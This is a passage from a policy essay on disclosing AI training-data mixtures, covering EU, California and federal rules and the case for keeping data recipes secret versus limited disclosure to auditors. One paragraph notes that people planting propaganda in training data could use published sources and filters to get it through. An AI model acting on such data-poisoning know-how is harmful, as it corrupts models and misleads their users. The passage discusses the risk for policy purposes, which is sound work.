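In the earlier dilution example, one pass over the pro-market newspaper's archive in pretraining made no difference to the average stance of the text, while seven passes in mid-training nearly cancelled the text's lean. A developer could fill in the EU template identically in both cases, because the template gives the amount of text only in broad bands, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

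The EU template requires a list of the most heavily scraped web domains, covering the top 10% by amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer). The list can show that a newspaper was crawled, but not what share of the content came from it. It also doesn't cover archives that publishers deliver as files. A newspaper that switched from open crawling to private delivery could therefore disappear from the list even if its weight in training increased.

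The summaries can be even vaguer. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI answered "other" to the question about licences. The AI Act also requires developers to keep more detailed technical documentation, including where their data came from and how they selected it. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation, but outside researchers can't. It is probably more useful for detecting one publisher's influence than any other document that current law requires.

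California's law comes closer to naming publishers because it requires disclosure of the sources or owners of datasets. But a high-level summary can describe them in general terms, and even a complete list of names would not show how much each one influenced the model. The federal rules could produce more evaluations of political neutrality. These would help with before-and-after comparisons if agencies published the results for every version, but they would not show which training data caused a change. The presidential order also directs agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

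### The case for secrecy

Developers have reasons to keep the mixture private. Much of the difference in quality between models comes from how developers choose and weight their data, and a competitor could copy a published recipe without paying for the experiments behind it. xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to give up trade secrets. Licensing contracts are also often confidential, and a publisher that learned its archive had been used seven times in training would probably ask for more money.

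Security is another reason. Graf and colleagues point out that people who want to plant propaganda in training data could use published sources and filters to work out what would get through. They add that nobody has yet measured how much this would help an attacker.

Ceron and colleagues argue for transparency because training data can help people understand and monitor models' politics. Rosenblat and colleagues want disclosure partly because outside tests are not enough, especially for small models. The error rates in the later experiments support this second argument. Without a good comparison model, an outsider can rarely establish that a company used an archive, let alone how much weight the archive had.

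Developers have the strongest case for secrecy when it covers the whole training recipe, but an audit of one publisher needs only part of it. A developer could disclose five facts about each large news licence: the publisher, the first model trained on its text, the training stage, the number of tokens left after filtering and the number of times the model was trained on them. Researchers would then know which models to compare, and rivals would learn little about the trillions of other tokens. If even these facts revealed too much, the developer could show them to an auditor bound by confidentiality, let the auditor choose the political questions, and publish only the difference between the models trained with and without the archive.
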